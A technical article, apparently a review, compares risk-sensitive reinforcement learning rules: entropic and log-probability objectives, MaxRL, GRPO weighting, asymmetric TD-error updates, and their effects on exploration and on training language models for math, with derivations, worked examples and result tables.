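| Rule | Curve in p | w(0.01) | w(0.5) | w(0.99) | w(0.01) ÷ w(0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic objective, β = 4 | (1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)) | 8.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 35 |
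| Rejection sampling, M = 16 | close to log p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 15 |
| Rejection sampling until success | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 | 99 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 | 1 |
| Division by the variance, large groups | log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 | 1 |

The last column is the most useful for comparing rules, because the learning rate can absorb any common factor. For the same reason, a comparison at equal learning rates can mislead. The weight 1/p is never below 1, so under plain gradient ascent the log p learner takes larger steps than REINFORCE at every success rate.

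The entropic objective fits neatly between the first and fourth rows. For positive β its weight can be written as

w(p) = 1/(β(p + s)), with s = 1/(e^β − 1).

Apart from the constant β, this is the 1/p rule with a small amount s added to the success rate. At β = 4, s is 0.019, so the weight behaves like 1/p for success rates well above 2% and levels off below that. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CurveRL* that the gradient of the entropic objective tends to the REINFORCE gradient as β goes to 0, and that β times the gradient tends to the gradient of log p as β goes to infinity.

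GRPO doesn't match the exponential transformation at any value of β, although Sun and colleagues place it on a continuum of risk preference with REINFORCE and the log p objective. As p increases, the exponential's weight falls steadily if β is positive and rises steadily if β is negative. GRPO's weight is high when p is near either 0 or 1, like that of a risk-seeking agent on hard questions and a risk-averse one on easy questions.

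Small groups narrow the differences between all these weights, because a group with no correct answers has no effect on training. At p = 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. Applying Davis and Recht's formula to Jiang and colleagues' estimator with β = 4 and 16 answers gives an average weight of about 2.7 at p = 0.01, instead of 8.72. The weight at p = 0.99 stays at 0.25, so the ratio between the two falls from 35 to about 11.

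### Training on log p

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is the natural objective for right-or-wrong tasks, since ordinary supervised learning also maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. They reach it through an expansion in pass@k:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Stopping after T terms gives the weight (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which interpolates between 1 and 1/p.

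MaxRL samples N answers and averages the gradients of the K correct ones, whereas REINFORCE divides the same sum by N. A group contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and in that case the MaxRL average is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p. Otherwise the estimate is zero, so the expected update is exactly the expansion of ∇log p stopped after N terms. Extra samples make the estimate less noisy in both methods, but in MaxRL they also move the objective closer to log p.

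The version that Tajwar and colleagues use in practice also subtracts the average gradient of all the answers and skips questions with no correct answer. Each answer's advantage is (r − r̂)/r̂, where r is its reward and r̂ is the fraction of answers that are correct. Skipping those questions removes one term from the expansion, leaving N − 1 terms.

The basic estimator that Tajwar and colleagues use is the same as Davis and Recht's rejection sampling with M answers. Tajwar and colleagues describe Davis and Recht's analysis as asymptotic and their own as its finite-sample complement, but Davis and Recht had already given the estimator's exact curve for finite M. Tajwar and colleagues add the interpretation in terms of pass@k, the practical version and the experiments.

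The first experiment used image classification, where ordinary supervised training can maximize log p exactly. A ResNet-50 network, starting from random weights, guessed which of 1,000 classes an image belonged to and received a reward of 1 for a correct guess. With at least 1,024 guesses per image, MaxRL came close to the supervised result. GRPO improved but did worse than MaxRL, and REINFORCE barely learned, with success rates still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

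REINFORCE may have failed partly because its steps were too small. At p = 0.001, MaxRL's weight with 1,024 guesses is about 640. At the start, this weight is much the same for every image because all of them are equally hard, so it acts like a larger learning rate. Tajwar and colleagues trained with momentum gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, doesn't cancel a factor shared by all the images. They tried learning rates up to 1.0, only ten times the rate they chose for all the methods. They caution that training from scratch may have caused the failure.

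In this experiment, GRPO's gradients were also largest for images with success rates near 0.5 and very small for hard images, even though its weight is largest near 0 and 1, because the weight is multiplied by ∇p. The one-parameter policy behaves the same way. Its update is w(p) · p(1 − p), which for GRPO is √(p(1 − p)) and peaks at 0.5. For log p, the update is 1 − p, which is largest for the hardest questions. A weight gives hard questions the largest updates only if it grows faster than p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0.

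Two more experiments are closer to how developers train language models. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes on a 17 × 17 grid. In the other, a language model with 360 million parameters trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for 50 passes through the data. The table gives the percentages solved in tests, including results for PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis that optimizes pass@k directly, here with k = 16.

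| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat PKPO at pass@16, which PKPO is designed to maximize. In a separate maze experiment with larger batches, MaxRL also achieved a higher pass@1 than RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that maximizes pass@1. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the PKPO result in the mazes, since training used 640,000 mazes from a pool of a million. PKPO had evidently not reached the maximum of its objective, so at least part of MaxRL's lead must come from the learning dynamics.

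On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. GRPO and RLOO also pushed the success rates on individual training questions towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out. This affects later learning because a question contributes nothing once every sampled answer to it is wrong.

With larger models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), the gains depended on how many answers the model could try. Given a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, models trained with MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than models trained with GRPO. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same base models and training questions, but with 8 answers per question instead of 16. On five math benchmarks, the smaller model's average pass@64 was 37.7% with MaxRL and 32.6% with GRPO, but its pass@1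 was only slightly higher with MaxRL, at 16.9% compared with 16.1%.

MaxRL is equivalent to an extreme risk-seeking agent only for right-or-wrong rewards. For graded rewards, Tajwar and colleagues propose maximizing log E[r], which depends only on the mean reward for each question, so risk doesn't affect it. It gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5 the same score as an even chance of 0 or 1, while a risk-seeking objective would score the gamble higher. This extension still outperformed GRPO in a maze task that gave higher rewards for shorter routes, so the benefit there came from giving more weight to hard mazes, not from risk-seeking.

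### Whether any curve is best

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any curve to p itself, and they think a curve's practical effects are hard to predict when there are many questions. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between the log loss and the hinge loss in classification, where neither is best for every task. For those who do prefer a particular curve h, they show that setting b(s) − a(s) = h′(s/(M − 1)) gives an objective that approaches h as M grows, if h is smooth.

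Sun and colleagues agree that no curve is best in general, and they reject the argument that log p inherits the advantages of maximum likelihood in statistics. Those advantages depend on data from a fixed population, but a reinforcement learning model generates its own answers, whose distribution changes with every update. Davis and Recht add that log p is an ordinary likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer.

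Sun and colleagues also criticize every rule whose weight depends on p alone. Early in training, most questions have success rates near zero, so they receive almost the same weight even though some are within the model's reach and others are not. Their method, CurveRL, estimates the distribution of recent success rates and gives more weight to questions that rank low in it and to success rates that are common in it. In their test with the smaller model, CurveRL reached 39.9% pass@64 and 17.1% pass@1, compared with 37.7% and 16.9% for MaxRL.

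Davis and Recht's doubt is strongest for models with enough capacity and time to master every question. The maze results show that a model can still be far from that point after 20,000 updates, and the choice of curve clearly matters then. However, the experiments mostly involve tasks where the model starts with low success rates and where solving more hard questions improves the score. None of them tests a negative β, so only the calculation supports the prediction that a risk-averse agent would be quickest to remove the last few errors from questions it has nearly mastered.

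## Transforming prediction errors instead of returns

Policy gradient methods weight whole episodes or whole answers. An agent that learns a value function gets a TD error after every step, so it can also become cautious by giving bad surprises more weight than good ones. Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch proposed this in a conference paper, *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), and published a longer version in 2002. If v is the current estimate, x the newer estimate formed after one more step, and α the step size, their rule is

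v ← v + α(1 − κ)(x − v) when x is at least v,

v ← v + α(1 + κ)(x − v) when x is below v.

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. Its sign convention is the opposite of β's, so a positive κ makes the agent risk-averse. When κ = 0, the rule is ordinary TD learning.

Neuneier and Mihatsch rejected planning for the worst case, because an investor who did so would never invest. They also objected to exponential utility, because its best policy can change over time in discounted tasks, as in the repeated lottery, and because they believed that no algorithm could learn it without a model of the task. However, algorithms that need no model now exist, including those of Thoppe and colleagues and a form of Q-learning that *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives for the undiscounted entropic objective.

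### A changed end point

Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and κ = 0.8. Good surprises then have a weight of 0.2 and bad ones a weight of 1.8. The estimate stops drifting when the two balance:

0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − v) = 0.5 × 1.8 × v,

which gives v = 0.1. A neutral learner settles at 0.5.

The cautious estimate equals the ordinary average for a coin that lands on 0 nine times as often as on 1. In general, the rule multiplies the odds of a disappointing outcome by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), however large the disappointment, whereas the exponential puts no limit on this factor. In the two-state task with the trap, taking the risk once is worth −6.5 at κ = 0.8, compared with −47.59 for the entropic agent with β = −0.1. Even so, any κ above about 0.053 makes safe play the best policy.

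The rule's estimate also scales in proportion to the reward. If the coin pays 0 or 10, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 1. But an entropic agent with β = −6.9 would value both the original coin and this one at 0.1.

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on a simulated stock whose price tended to rise but was more likely to crash the higher it went. The agent could hold cash or stock and paid a fee for switching from cash to stock. At κ = 0.3 it became more reluctant to buy, at κ = 0.8 it also became more cautious about stock it already held, and at κ = 0.9 it invested in only five situations. They simulated 10,000 runs for each of three policies, starting from a point where a crash was likely. The policies trained with κ = 0.2 and 0.4 had fewer losses than the neutral policy, and their gains were not significantly different from those of the neutral policy.

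### The same end point, reached more slowly

If the reward is always 1, every learner ends at v = 1 whatever κ is, because nothing is random. With a step size of 0.1 and κ = 0.8, each update closes 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the remaining gap, so an estimate that starts at 0 takes about 114 updates to reach 0.9. If the reward later drops to 0, each update closes 0.1 × 1.8 = 18% of the gap.

| κ | Updates to rise from 0 to 0.9 | Updates to fall from 1 to 0.1 |
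|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 114 | 12 |
| 0 | 22 | 22 |
| −0.8 | 12 | 114 |

The cautious learner therefore updates its value estimate almost ten times as fast after negative prediction errors as after positive ones. The task involves no risk, so risk does not explain why the estimate rises slowly.

With random rewards, the speed of learning depends on how often the reward arrives. For a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average update closes a fraction α(1 + κ − 2κp) of the gap between the current estimate and its end point. For a fair coin this fraction is α, so the cautious learner approaches 0.1 as quickly as the neutral one approaches 0.5. Caution slows learning most when the agent nearly always succeeds. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.8, the cautious learner closes 3.6% of the gap per update at p = 0.9 and 16.4% at p = 0.1, while the neutral learner always closes 10%.

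A larger step size can restore the speed of the climb. With α = 0.5, the cautious learner again needs 22 updates to reach 0.9, but a single bad reward of 0 cuts its estimate by 90%. On the fair coin, the standard deviation of its estimate rises from 0.042 to 0.117. A neutral learner with α = 0.1 has about the same standard deviation, but its estimate fluctuates around 0.5, while the cautious learner's fluctuates around 0.1.

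### Convergence and the contraction rate

For values stored in a table, Neuneier and Mihatsch give a bound on how quickly errors shrink. If each update averages over all possible next states, it multiplies the largest error by at most

1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ).

This factor is below 1 for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, so there is one solution, and the corresponding Q-learning algorithm converges to it with probability one under the usual conditions. As |κ| approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 and the guaranteed progress shrinks toward zero. Neuneier and Mihatsch note that a larger step size can partly compensate.

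They state the bound for every α below 1, which is too broad. When an outcome is worse than expected, a cautious agent's estimate moves by α(1 + κ) times the prediction error. If α(1 + κ) exceeds 1, the estimate overshoots and the largest error can grow. A later paper with the same title, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* by Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), proves a bound with the same factor for step sizes up to 1/(1 + |κ|), or about 0.56 at κ = 0.8. The mistake doesn't affect the convergence of Q-learning, because its step sizes shrink towards zero.

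The bound describes the slowest case, which some tasks attain. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, so that the true value is 10. With α = 0.1, even a neutral learner needs 230 updates to raise its estimate from 0 to 9, because each update uses its own low estimate of future rewards. A cautious learner with κ = 0.8 needs 1,151. If the rewards then stopped, the cautious learner's estimate would take only 127 updates to fall from 10 to 1. The bound is the same for κ = −0.8, because it must cover errors of both signs, but then the estimate falls more slowly than it rises.

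### Other curves on the error

Shen and colleagues replace the two weights with any increasing function u of the TD error δ, so that the estimate moves by α(u(δ) − x₀), where x₀ is a fixed reference level. They prove that Q-learning with this update converges with probability one if the slope of u stays between two positive constants, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The sign-weighted rule is the case where u has slope 1 − κ for positive δ and 1 + κ for negative δ.

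A learner that is guaranteed to converge can still learn very slowly. Shen and colleagues suggest a step size of 1/N on the Nth visit, a common choice that meets their conditions for convergence. With a constant reward of 1, the neutral learner's first update moves its estimate from 0 to 1. The learner with κ = 0.8 needs about 47,000 updates to reach 0.9, because its steps become small while its estimate is still far from 1.

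The exponential also belongs to this family. If the estimate moves by α(exp(βδ) − 1)/β, it stops drifting when

E[exp(β(x − v))] = 1, which means v = (1/β) log E[exp(βx)].

This is the entropic value of x, and the agent learns it from one sample at a time, without taking the logarithm of a sample average. Because the exponential's slope has no upper limit, Shen and colleagues replace the exponential with straight lines outside the range of errors possible at the solution. This leaves the solution unchanged when rewards are bounded. *Risk Sensitivity with Exponential Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Pereira Neto, 2023) also shows that transforming the errors exponentially leads to the same value as learning the exponential utility directly, although direct learning was more stable in its experiments.

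Shen and colleagues tested their method on the choices of thirty young adults playing a stock-market game. The game had seven states, and players invested 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros at each decision. Each person played 80 rounds of three decisions, and their investments determined which state came next. Always investing heavily led to a path with an average return of 90 per round, while always investing little led to one with an average loss of 9.75. In the last 60 trials, 17 people mostly followed the first path, 6 mostly followed the second, and 7 had no clear preference.

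The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, where a lower score means a better fit after a penalty for extra parameters. A model that applied a curve to each reward scored 23.1 lower than ordinary Q-learning, and one that applied the same type of curve to the TD error scored 500.1 lower. Moving the curve from the reward to the TD error therefore improved the score far more than adding it to the reward had.

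For most people, however, the fitted curves were concave for good surprises and convex for bad ones, which shrinks large surprises of either kind relative to small ones. These curves didn't resemble those of a cautious agent with positive κ. The experiment supports a nonlinear response to prediction errors, but it's weak evidence that people simply learn faster from bad news.

### A smooth weight that assumes a bell curve

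Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an update as simple as the sign-weighted rule that would also estimate the free energy, another name for the entropic value. They state that no such sample-by-sample method existed for general distributions, although the exponential update of Shen and colleagues already provided one for bounded rewards. Their own rule is

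v ← v + 2α · σ(βδ) · δ, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The weight 2σ(βδ) lies between 0 and 2. When β is negative, the weight is above 1 for negative prediction errors and below 1 for positive ones. It equals 1 at δ = 0 for every β, so small errors of either sign get nearly equal weight. The sign-weighted rule, in contrast, weights positive and negative errors differently even when they are tiny.

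The rule finds the entropic value exactly if x has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let its mean be μ and its variance s². A surprise of +δ is then exp(−2δ(v − μ)/s²) times as likely as one of −δ, and its weight is exp(βδ) times as large. The two factors cancel for every δ at once when

v = μ + (β/2)s²,

which is the entropic value of a Gaussian. Other distributions don't produce this cancellation. On the fair coin with β = −4, the rule settles at 0.037, while the true entropic value is 0.169, so the agent is considerably more cautious than its β implies.

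Delétang and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations with 4,000 samples. For Gaussian data, the estimates settled around the right values, and when β was far from zero they did so more slowly but with smaller fluctuations. For data spread evenly between −2 and 2, they settled at the wrong values for every nonzero β, though a higher β still gave a higher estimate. The proof covers only the average update, and convergence from individual samples remains a conjecture in the paper. The theorem of Shen and colleagues doesn't prove it either, because the new update doesn't always increase with the error. At β = −4, a positive error of 1 moves the estimate only about a quarter as far as an error of 0.32.

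This weighting also affects learning speed. With β = −4 and a step size of 0.1, the estimate takes about 110 updates to rise from 0 to 0.9 when the reward is always 1, and 14 to fall from 1 to 0.1 when the reward is always 0. These speeds are similar to those of the sign-weighted learner with κ = 0.8. Rising from 0.9 to 0.99 takes only 24 more updates, while the sign-weighted learner needs another 114. If the estimate starts 3 units too low, however, the first update moves it by only about four millionths of a unit. Delétang and colleagues warn that a poor starting estimate can make learning very slow, and recommend setting a minimum weight, especially for the first few updates.

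### Neural networks

A table gives every state its own estimate, but a neural network shares parameters between states, so a positive prediction error in one state can offset a negative one in another. If a network can't distinguish two equally common states, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1, its prediction errors match those from the fair coin. At κ = 0.8 it values both states at 0.1. The transformation treats the network's inability to tell the states apart as risk, although the task contains none.

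The effect of κ on learning speed also depends on the optimizer. While all the errors are positive, Adam largely cancels their common factor of 1 − κ, so a risk-averse network's estimate could rise towards a constant reward almost as fast as a risk-neutral network's. Adam doesn't cancel the relative weights of positive and negative errors in the same batch, so κ still changes the values the network converges to.

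Delétang and colleagues tested their rule with deep networks trained with the Adam optimizer. The agent had 25 steps to reach a pill worth 1 point and lost a point for every step spent in water, while wind pushed it in a random direction half the time. They trained five agents, with β from −0.8 to 0.8, and ran each finished policy 1,000 times. Time in the water increased steadily with β. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return, and the most cautious one stayed far from the water but sometimes failed to reach the pill. The rule therefore also produced the intended order of risk attitudes in neural networks, but comparing finished policies doesn't show how quickly each agent learned.

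In a second test, agents repeatedly chose between a certain and a risky payoff, and the results were less consistent. Agents with higher β generally accepted more risk, but those with β of −0.5 and −1 chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs, for which Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation. Their neutral agent was also slightly cautious, which they attribute to random exploration during training.

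Theory covers approximation only in restricted cases. Neuneier and Mihatsch extend their convergence result to values that are linear in a set of features, but only for problems where the agent's sole decision is when to stop. Köse and Ruszczyński (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, study linear values for a fixed policy and a different algorithm, which estimates the risk of the next state separately instead of weighting errors by their sign. Their convergence proof requires

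γ√(1 + D) < 1,

where D is the largest proportional change that the risk measure can make to any transition probability. For the measure of risk implied by the sign-weighted rule, D can be as high as 2κ/(1 − κ). At γ = 0.99, the condition is then certain to hold only for κ up to about 0.01. It is a sufficient condition, so learning may well converge for larger κ, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

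### Changing environments

With a constant step size, the asymmetry lasts as long as the environment keeps changing. Suppose the reward alternates between 50 steps at 1 and 50 steps at 0, with α = 0.1. By the end of each good period, the neutral estimate has reached 0.995, but the cautious estimate, with κ = 0.8, has reached only 0.64, and it loses nearly all of that within the next 12 steps. If the periods were much shorter, the cautious estimate would hover near 0.1, as it does for the coin, so the learner responds to predictable changes over time in the same way as to chance.

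Psychologists study this kind of adaptation with reversal tasks, in which the best option changes partway through. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to model a reversal task with three options and rewards of 0 or 1. It gives each person a learning rate η₊ for outcomes that are better than expected and a rate η₋ for those that are worse, and interprets a higher η₋ as greater sensitivity to losses or missing rewards. In the notation above, α is the average of the two rates and κ is (η₋ − η₊)/(η₋ + η₊).

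In the model, the same two learning rates determine both a person's attitude to risk and how quickly they respond to change, which an experiment could test. Someone with rates of 0.02 and 0.18 should value a fair coin at 0.1 and need almost ten times as many trials to adjust to an improvement as to an equally large deterioration. If separate tests of risk attitude and adjustment speed gave different values of κ, a single pair of learning rates could not explain both.

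## How the transformation changes exploration

The transformation can change the weight of an experience only if the agent has that experience. If a delivery robot never takes the ramp, it has no return from that route to transform. Papers on risk-seeking training often present it as a way to improve exploration, but they use "exploration" to mean three different behaviors.

### Three behaviors with one name

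Suppose a player has three slot machines. Machine A always pays 0.6. Machine B pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the player knows from 10,000 pulls. Machine C always pays the same amount, but nobody has pulled it yet. A player who explores to gain information pulls C once, which reveals all there is to know about it. A player who likes gambles prefers B to A, and with β = 4 values B at 0.83 however many times they have pulled it. A player who keeps their choices spread out might pull each machine a third of the time, and would continue to do so after learning what C pays.

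The entropic objective directly changes how much the agent favors or avoids risk. It depends on the probabilities of the returns but not on how often the agent has tried an action, so it gives the agent no reason to try an action just to learn about it. It also doesn't reward the agent for spreading its choices across actions. It can affect information-seeking or the spread of choices only indirectly, through the way the agent learns.

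Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it (machine C) and aleatoric if no amount of data would (machine B). *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it confuses the two. The proof concerns Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible average payout for each action from its beliefs and picks the action with the highest draw. If the agent instead draws from the possible payouts of a single pull, half the time it draws a 1 for machine B and chooses B over A. B pays 0.1 less on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.05 per pull forever. An agent that drew from its beliefs about the average would soon stop choosing B.

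Agents that seek out actions with variable returns have the same problem. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) points out that the randomness of the returns never goes away, so a simple bonus for variance keeps drawing the agent to high-variance actions. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) makes the agent optimistic about what it doesn't yet know and pessimistic about noise.

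### The same exponential, applied to beliefs

An exponential utility can make an agent seek information if its average is taken over the agent's beliefs instead of over chance outcomes. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) gives an agent a risk-seeking utility of this kind and proves a bound on its regret, the reward it loses while learning. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) writes the utility as τ(exp(x/τ) − 1), so 1/τ corresponds to β.

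Suppose the agent's belief about an action's average reward is a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. At β = 4, the entropic value of this belief is 0.5 + (4/2) × 0.2² = 0.58, a bonus of 0.08 over the mean. Once the agent has collected enough data to shrink the standard deviation to 0.02, the value falls to 0.5008 and the bonus to 0.0008. Machine B's value stays at 0.83 however much data the agent collects, because its randomness comes from the machine itself rather than from the agent's uncertainty about it.

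O'Donoghue's agent also spreads its choices across actions, picking each with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). The parameter τ therefore controls both how the agent responds to uncertainty and how evenly it divides its choices. The designer can choose a fixed τ that minimizes the regret bound or change τ on a schedule.

### When spreading out is the best policy

In a task with a single decision, the exponential utility is linear in the action probabilities, so some single action is always optimal. A policy that mixes actions can be strictly better only under a different kind of objective. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) studies one such objective, in which the agent gets M attempts and only the best counts.

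In the simplest example, the agent assigns probability 0.75 to option 1 giving a reward of 1 and option 0 giving nothing, and probability 0.25 to the reverse. With one attempt, the agent should always pick option 1. With two attempts, it should pick option 1 with probability 0.75 each time, because repeating a wrong choice gains nothing. With three attempts, the best probability is 0.63.

The entropic objective can have a similar effect if the designer calculates it separately for each possible world and then averages over the agent's beliefs. At β = 4, the best probability of picking option 1 is 0.76. When β is below log 3, about 1.1, the agent should always pick option 1. Under both objectives, the agent spreads its choices because it does not know which option pays. If it knows that option 1 pays, the best policy always picks that option for every M, and M affects only the speed of learning.

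Nishimori and colleagues built their objective into PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and tested it on two sets of computer games, MinAtar and Craftax. On MinAtar, their agents earned more reward and had more spread-out policies than PPO with an explicit bonus for spread. The best results came at 1.2 to 1.4 attempts (the formula allows fractions). On Craftax, the agents did about as well as a carefully tuned PPO. The agents had no explicit model of their own uncertainty, so Nishimori and colleagues used fluctuations in the agents' value estimates during training as a substitute. They note that more attempts also slow convergence when the estimates barely fluctuate, so the game results don't show how much of the gain came from uncertainty and how much from slower convergence.

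### How the best option can lose probability

Jiang and colleagues argue that risk-seeking helps even when every reward is fixed and the agent has only one attempt. An example with a bandit, a task with a single decision, shows why. The bandit has three options, called arms, that always pay 1, 0.6 and 0, and the starting policy picks them with probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. This is a softmax policy, in which each arm has an adjustable score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

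One exact gradient step with learning rate α raises the score of arm i by α · πᵢ · Aᵢ, where πᵢ is the arm's probability and Aᵢ its advantage. Since the probabilities must still sum to one, the log-probability of the best arm changes by about

α · (π₁A₁ − Σⱼ πⱼ²Aⱼ).

The neutral learner's average reward is 0.55, so the advantages are 0.45 for the best arm, 0.05 for the 0.6 arm and −0.55 for the worst arm. The best arm has nine times the advantage of the 0.6 arm, but the policy picks the 0.6 arm 90 times as often. The 0.6 arm's score therefore rises ten times as much, and the best arm loses probability even though its score also rises.

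The table uses the risk-sensitive advantage formula for the other values of β. The last column gives the change in the best arm's log-probability divided by α.

| β | Advantage of the arm paying 1 | Advantage of the arm paying 0.6 | Advantage of the arm paying 0 | Change for the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −1.20 | −0.084 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.032 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 | −0.34 | −0.012 |
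| 4 | 1.04 | 0.01 | −0.23 | +0.003 |
| 8 | 2.55 | −0.02 | −0.12 | +0.039 |
| 16 | 5.37 | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.097 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.018 |

The change becomes positive at a β of about 3.6. The cautious learner, with β = −4, mostly learns to avoid the arm that pays 0. Most of the probability that arm loses goes to the 0.6 arm, and the best arm's probability falls more than two and a half times as fast as it does for the neutral learner.

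With exact gradients, the neutral learner recovers if it keeps taking small steps. Its probability of choosing the best arm falls to just under 0.5%, then rises, and passes 50% after about 600 units of time (one unit is ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1). With β = 8, the probability passes 50% after about 50 units. Between t = 50 and t = 500, the neutral learner's average reward rises only from 0.592 to 0.603, so someone watching the learning curve would reasonably conclude that the learner had converged on the wrong arm.

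Sampling makes recovery harder because the curve can strengthen the agent's response to a rare success only after the agent finds that success by chance. If the learner estimates its gradient from groups of 16 choices, 85% of the groups don't include the best arm. In those groups the 0.6 arm is the best one available, so even a risk-seeking learner makes the 0.6 arm more likely. The expected change for the best arm then falls from +0.039 to about +0.012 at β = 8, and from +0.003 to about −0.002 at β = 4.

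### Why a larger β eventually slows learning

Jiang and colleagues prove three lemmas about a single exact gradient step with a softmax policy. If at least one action has a reward strictly between the best and the worst, the risk-neutral step lowers the probability of the best action for some policies. They prove this by constructing a policy like the one in the example, with nearly all its probability on the second-best action and just enough on the worst to keep the second-best action's reward above the policy's average.

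The next lemma states that, for any policy, every sufficiently large β raises the probability of the best action. The proof shows that

β ≥ (1/Δ) · log(1/π*)

is enough, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and π* is the current probability of the best action. Above this value, every other action has a negative advantage. In the example the condition gives 11.5, about three times the β that the learner actually needs. If the best arm started at one in a million, the condition would give 34.5.

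According to the remaining lemma, once β is large enough, increasing it further shrinks the improvement but keeps it positive. In the example, the improvement peaks at a β of about 16. Beyond that, the best arm already dominates the average of exp(βR), so its advantage approaches (1/β) · (1/π* − 1), or 99/β, and the step gets smaller as β grows.

This slowdown comes from the step size, and a larger learning rate would remove it. Sun and colleagues had to multiply the entropic gradient by β to get a useful limit for right-or-wrong rewards, and the same correction works here. The change for the best arm, multiplied by β, is 1.55 at β = 16 and 1.80 at both β = 32 and β = 100. Jiang and colleagues recommend against a very large β because it hinders convergence, but they compare values of β at the same learning rate in their lemma.

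The toy problem with 100 options is also a bandit, and its results fit the lemmas. Only the learners with β of 4 or more escaped the 0.6 option, and the largest values of β slowed learning. The threshold of 4 depends on the starting probabilities and the gaps between rewards, so its closeness to the 3.6 in the three-armed example is a coincidence.

### Results from training language models

Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on math problems with β = 2 and compared them with models trained by GRPO. They left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, so their baseline is the same algorithm with β = 0. The table gives average percentages across six math benchmarks for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B.

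| Model | Training data | Pass@1, β = 0 | Pass@1, β = 2 | Pass@32, β = 0 | Pass@32, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

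The risk-seeking models gained 1.6 to 5 points at pass@32, while pass@1 stayed level or rose by up to 2.6 points. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. With the 7B model trained on DeepMath, methods that optimize pass@k directly scored higher than the risk-seeking model at pass@32 (49.8% and 51.0%) but about two points lower at pass@1.

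These gains more likely come from the change in weights between questions than from the effect described in the lemma about losing the best action. With β = 2, a question gets more weight than under neutral training if the model answers it correctly less than about 34% of the time, and less weight otherwise. The lemma doesn't apply here because it requires a reward strictly between the best and the worst, and the answers to these problems were either right or wrong. For a single question with such rewards, a small exact gradient step never lowers the success probability, whatever the value of β.

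The detailed results fit this explanation. On five of the benchmarks, 8% of the problems that the neutral 7B model never solved became occasionally solvable with β = 2, while 3% moved the other way. Only 3% of problems went from always solved to usually solved, and 1% did the reverse. Across β = 0, 2, 4 and 8, models with a higher β solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the slower growth may prevent overfitting. Giving less weight to questions the model already answers well would also slow the growth.

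They also tried lowering β gradually from a high value during training, switching to neutral training partway through, and giving harder questions a higher β. None of these improved on a fixed β of 2 at pass@1. If a high β helped mainly by letting the agent escape a bad starting point early, a schedule that began high should have done well. This result therefore also counts against the bandit as a model of the language experiments.

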